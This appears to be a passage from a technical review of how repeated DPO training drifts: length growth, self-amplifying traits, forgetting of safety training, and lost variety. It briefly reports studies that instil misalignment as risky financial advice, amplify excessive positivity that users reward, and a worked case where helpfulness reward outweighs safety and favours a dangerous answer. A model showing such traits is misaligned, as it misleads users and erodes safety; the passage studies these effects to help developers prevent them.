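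One possible explanation is that merging strengthens the anchor to earlier models. If averaging the weights roughly averaged the log-probabilities, and all models counted equally, a constant reward would count about 1.8 times (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) after three exact rounds, compared with three times under ordinary resets. Ordinary resets at β = 0.16 would give about the same total, but Fu and Xue report no such run. They also report no run with the original SFT model as a fixed reference, so their results don't show how much of the late decline comes from the resets. A simple average of the models scored 63.7%, so the learned weights mattered.

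Merging has a storage cost, since the developer has to keep every checkpoint and load them all to learn the weights. Another remedy, rDPO, leaves the reference alone and corrects the loss. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the corrected loss is

L = [(1 − ε) · L_DPO(y_w, y_l) − ε · L_DPO(y_l, y_w)] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, this equals the DPO loss with correct labels. rDPO scored 65.9% in the same comparison, 6.2 points above the third round of ordinary DPO. However, the developer must estimate ε, and the correction assumes label errors are random. The correction also keeps the weight on a pair from falling below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 when ε = 0.1, so training keeps increasing margins that are already large.

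A larger β might help too. The derivation of DPO implies that it keeps the policy closer to the reference, because the target relative margin is the reward gap divided by β. Fu and Xue write that a large β may let the policy move too far from the reference, which could mislead readers who try this.

### Answers that grow longer

Even one DPO run with a fixed reference can make a model's answers much longer. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 for the summaries. Yet the trained models wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data. Smaller values of β produced longer answers.

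In a simple model, a tiny bias towards longer answers can have a large effect. Suppose the reference has a 0.5% probability of ending its answer at each token, so that answers average 200 tokens, and the judge's reward rises by 0.0001 per token. An answer 100 tokens longer than another of equal quality would then win only 50.25% of comparisons. At β = 0.1, a stage trained to its exact optimum multiplies an answer's probability by e^0.001 for each token in it, which raises the average length to 250 tokens. If the reference resets after every stage, the average reaches 332, 497 and 988 tokens after the next three stages. If the original model remains the reference, the average stays at 250.

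Real datasets are too small to reveal such a weak bias, but biases in practice can be much stronger. Park and colleagues note that GPT-4, often used as the judge, strongly prefers longer responses.

Their remedy charges the policy α units of reward per token. The derivation of DPO then gives

L = −log σ(β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref) + α(|y_w| − |y_l|))

The length penalty's added term is positive when the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one, which reduces the weight on the pair, and the weight rises when the chosen answer is shorter. Penalised models trained at small values of β wrote answers about as long as those of unpenalised models at β = 0.5, but had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries. They had also moved further from the reference model. Length was only weakly related to KL divergence in these experiments, so developers need to measure length separately.

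In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) applied the penalty over several rounds. They started with OpenChat 3.5, a model built on Mistral 7B, and used the latest model as both the starting checkpoint and the reference in each round. The first round used existing answers. In the next two, the latest model generated two answers to each prompt and a 34-billion-parameter reward model ranked them. The table gives win rates on two chat benchmarks and scores on MT-Bench.

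| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | 12.4% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| One round | 29.6% | 30.4% | 22.1% | 6.50 |
| Three rounds, no penalty | 45.5% | 57.6% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| Three rounds, with penalty | 50.5% | 50.3% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

Without the penalty, answers averaged 5,600 characters by the third round, almost three times the length of GPT-4's, and contained meaningless repetition. With it, the average stayed near 2,000 characters through all three rounds. The paper's text gives the length-adjusted win rate without the penalty as 12%, but this is probably a mistake for the 12-point gap between the adjusted and unadjusted rates. Extra rounds did not help on every benchmark, as the Arena-Hard score was highest after one round.

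The researchers used α = 0.02 from the second round onwards. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, this adds 1 to the value inside the sigmoid and lowers the pair's initial weight from 0.50 to 0.27. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the initial weight rises to 0.73.

Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, was 72.0% before training and 73.7% after the first round. It then fell to 66.4% and 65.8% in the two rounds with the length penalty. The penalty may discourage the written working that mathematics problems need. But mathematics scores also fell over several rounds in the self-rewarding experiment with Llama 2, which had no length penalty, so the extra rounds could be responsible. Liu, Zhou and colleagues do not report GSM8K scores for three rounds without the penalty, which would help to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the extra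 rounds.

The penalty also accumulates across resets. If it overcorrects the bias in the simple model by 0.0001 per token, the average length falls from 200 tokens to 167, 143 and 125 over three stages. A developer may therefore have to adjust α between stages. Other methods control length through the data. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) covers length-instruction DPO, which trains on prompts that specify a length, and the Olmo 3 developers limited the difference in length within some of their pairs. Both methods avoid applying the same per-token penalty to every task, but the developer has to prepare suitable data.

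### Traits that feed on themselves

A model's own tendencies can also become the training signal. If users usually prefer a provider's latest model to older ones, and the provider trains on those preferences, any trait that distinguishes the latest model may grow. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, simulated an extreme version of this, in which users always prefer the latest model. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect.)

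The DPO experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and four traits: superstitious optimism, a mystical and effusive tone, cynicism about human nature, and misalignment in the form of risky financial advice. The first cycle gave the model a trait using 100 preference pairs, in which the chosen answers displayed the trait and the rejected answers came from the original model. In each later cycle, the latest model wrote the chosen answers and the original model wrote the rejected ones. These later cycles used 40 to 160 pairs and values of β from 0.025 to 0.4. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100 in answers to 12 questions.

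When every cycle continued from the last model, optimism and the mystical tone reliably grew across a wide range of settings, in some runs to extreme levels. Cynicism grew moderately, and misalignment hardly at all. Traits mostly stayed level when every cycle restarted from the original model, except with a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each cycle. Even then, the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

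In both set-ups, the reference was the model that each cycle started from. Restarting therefore changed both the starting checkpoint and the reference, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

A derivation suggests that the starting checkpoint mattered more. In cycle k, the chosen answers come from π_(k−1) and the rejected ones from π_0. With unlimited data, the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit reward equals

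log[π_(k−1)(y | x)/π_0(y | x)] + a constant for the prompt

Let d be the increase in a trait's log-odds relative to the original model. A cycle that reaches its exact optimum multiplies d by 1 + 1/β if the reference is the latest model, and by 1/β if the reference is the original model. At β = 0.1, these factors are 11 and 10, so the trait would grow rapidly in both cases.

The restarted models showed no such growth, so training probably stopped far short of the optimum. Each step used two pairs, so a cycle with 160 pairs had only 80 steps. In runs this short, the result depends mainly on where training starts. The small movements add up when each cycle continues from the last, whereas restarted cycles each make a similar movement from the same starting point.

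The reference could still affect how fast the trait grows. If a cycle continued from the last model but kept the original as its reference, a pair on which the policy had already gained 10 nats would have a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5 at β = 0.1, so the trait would probably grow more slowly. Testing this would require two more set-ups, one that continues training with the original reference and one that restarts with the latest reference.

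Continuing from the last model does not always amplify traits. Roe and colleagues also trained a model repeatedly on documents it had written, without restarting it, and found no significant growth in traits. Repeated SFT mostly left traits stable or weakened them. Unlike imitation, DPO also pushes the model away from the rejected answers. Traits still grew when those answers came from the model two cycles earlier instead of the original model, so growth only requires the rejected answers to show less of the trait than the chosen ones.

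Most DPO models remained fairly coherent as their traits grew, although their sentences became much shorter in the examples the researchers examined closely. This makes repeated DPO more worrying than repeated SFT, where amplified traits usually came with obvious breakdowns, such as answers made almost entirely of emojis.

Roe and colleagues recommend limiting the number of DPO cycles that build on consecutive checkpoints. They also advise developers to track unwanted traits that users tend to reward, such as excessive positivity. Restarting discards useful improvements along with unwanted traits, so the developer has to teach the improvements again, for example by pooling the data from earlier cycles. The evidence is limited because the model was small, the datasets were tiny, and real users don't always prefer the latest model.

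### Abilities and safety behaviour that later stages erase

Drift can also mean losing something that an earlier stage taught. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, study this problem for DPO and SFT. They measure success by a weighted sum of the two losses:

λ · L_DPO + (1 − λ) · L_SFT

They prove that for some datasets, running DPO and then SFT leaves this sum above its minimum by an amount that does not shrink with longer training. For example, the SFT data might contain answers A and B equally often, while labellers prefer A 75% of the time. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest when the log-probability of A exceeds that of B by about 11 nats, but the SFT loss is lowest when the two are equal. If each stage runs long enough, the model ends near the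 target of the last stage, however well it learned the first.

The theorem shows only that conflicting datasets of this kind exist. The result doesn't depend on updating the reference, because the final SFT stage has no reference. When SFT comes first, the SFT model can act as the reference for DPO, but Fernando and colleagues argue that even KL regularisation can't prevent forgetting, because the preference data cover different prompts from the SFT data. DPO's reference term protects less against forgetting than a true KL penalty, since it acts only through the pairs in the dataset.

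The joint training method ALRIGHT addresses the conflict directly by picking one of the two losses at random at each step, choosing DPO with probability λ. Its variant MAXRIGHT adapts the choice as training proceeds. For Llama 3 8B, the paper reports best-case improvements over sequential training of 3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 31% in win rate.

Alternating between the two losses takes much less memory than computing both at every step. But joint training needs both datasets from the start, so a developer who collects new preferences after releasing a model has to rerun earlier training or accept some forgetting.

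When both stages use DPO, the reference can preserve earlier training. In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) train a model for helpfulness and then safety, or the reverse, using the first stage's model as the reference for the second. If each stage is solved exactly, the composition formula shows that the final model is optimised for the total reward r + λg in either order, where r is the helpfulness reward, g is the safety reward and λ is a safety weight.

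In tests on Alpaca-7B, the method improved both helpfulness and harmlessness compared with Safe RLHF, a reinforcement learning method that scores the two qualities with separate models. The order of the stages made some difference in practice, which suggests that they did not reach their exact optima.

Resetting the reference keeps the earlier stage's safety reward in the total, but this doesn't guarantee safe answers, because a helpfulness reward can outweigh it. For example, a detailed answer to a dangerous request might have a helpfulness reward 1 higher than a refusal's and a safety reward 0.5 lower. At β = 0.1, helpfulness training shifts the margin 10 nats towards the dangerous answer, while safety training shifts it 5λ nats towards the refusal. If the original model gave the two answers equal probability, the refusal is more likely only when λ is above 2.

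*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons about reinforcement learning, argues for SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. It recommends using DPO to establish politeness and safety before reinforcement learning optimises strongly for task reward, which might otherwise weaken them. This order gives reinforcement learning a safer starting point but doesn't guarantee that the safety training survives. The recommendation rests on argument rather than an experiment, and in the Olmo 3 results, reinforcement learning did reduce chat scores that DPO had raised.

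The choice of training method may also matter. *TMS* (2026) cites several studies in which reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than SFT when the data changed. DPO on a fixed dataset may not have the same advantage, because it doesn't train on the model's current answers as reinforcement learning does.

Another remedy is replay, which mixes pairs from earlier stages into the current data. In multi-round experiments by Tsai and colleagues, reusing some older pairs appeared to improve the final model. Replay needs access to the old data and uses computation that could go to new data. The choice of reference model also determines whether replay preserves an old preference or strengthens it.

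If an earlier stage raised a pair's margin by 29 nats at β = 0.1, the pair's implicit preference is about 95%. Making the latest model the reference for this pair returns its gradient weight to 0.5, and training pushes the margin further. If the developer instead keeps the old reference margin, the weight is only 0.05, rising to 0.27 if later training reduces the gain to 10 nats. Keeping the old margin therefore makes the pair act mainly as a safeguard against forgetting. This is easy to implement because DPO needs only one stored number per pair, so old and new pairs can have different references. The idea follows from the gradient, but experiments are needed to show how well it works.

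Developers can also average the weights of models from different stages. Wachi and colleagues use this to adjust the balance between helpfulness and safety without another training run. If averaging weights also averaged log-odds, it would undo part of the new learning along with part of the forgetting. For example, suppose a stage raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 95% but lowers the share of polite answers from 73% to 50%. Averaging the models from before and after the stage equally would give 81% correct answers and 62% polite ones. Losing part of the new gain matters little when the gain is larger than the task requires.

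Neural networks are not linear in their weights, so averaging the weights of real models can work better or much worse than a linear approximation predicts. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists averaging as a known remedy for forgetting, but reports that merging failed to reduce it in its own test, even with only two models. Averaging takes little compute, but developers need to test the merged model on both old and new tasks.

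An averaged model can also be used solely as the reference. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes SALSA, which averages several SFT checkpoints to make the reference for later preference training. TPMM-DPO differs by including models from successive DPO rounds. In both cases, the developer does not have to deploy the averaged model, because it only has to give useful margins on the preference pairs.

### Answers that become less varied

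Repeated training can make a model's answers more alike even when many are equally good, possibly because of small, consistent errors in the judge's scores. Suppose a prompt has a large number of equally good answers, all equally likely at first, and the judge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. At β = 0.1, one exact stage gives the answers' log-probabilities a standard deviation of 0.5. The effective number of answers, defined as the exponential of the entropy, falls to 88% of its original value.

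If the judge makes the same errors at every stage and the reference resets each time, the spread after three stages is 1.5 and the effective number falls to 32%. If the errors are new and independent at each stage, the effective number falls only to 69%. If the errors repeat but the original model remains the reference throughout, it stays at 88%. A fixed reference therefore limits the loss of variety in exact training but doesn't prevent it.

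Updating the reference during training can give a better trade-off between quality and variety than keeping it fixed, even if the model loses variety as training proceeds. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, measuring variety with Self-BLEU, which scores how much a model's answers overlap with one another. At the same level of overlap, answers from TR-DPO, which updates the reference, had higher quality ratings than DPO's.

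Variety can increase as a trait grows. Roe and colleagues measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in an answer. It rose in the optimism runs as the trait became stronger, because the models expressed the trait in more ways. In three runs with small β and larger datasets, coherence broke down and the branching factor then fell sharply. A developer who tracks only variety could miss the early growth of a trait.

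Earlier remedies for reduced variety include sampling some answers from older models and raising the sampling temperature. Both give the next round a wider choice of pairs, but they also bring in weaker answers. A larger β slows the loss of variety but also slows the intended improvement.

Wachi and colleagues suggest that their constraint could protect variety by requiring a minimum level of entropy. One way to apply this idea is to add τ times the policy's entropy to the penalised objective, which gives

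π* ∝ π_ref^(β/(β + τ)) · exp(r/(β + τ))

The entropy bonus weakens the influence of the reward, as a larger β would, but it also flattens the reference distribution. With τ = β, the original model's log-probabilities have half their usual weight after one stage. If the reference is reset to the newly trained model after each stage, they have only one eighth after three. An entropy bonus that is safe in a single stage could therefore remove the original model's preference for fluent text over several stages.
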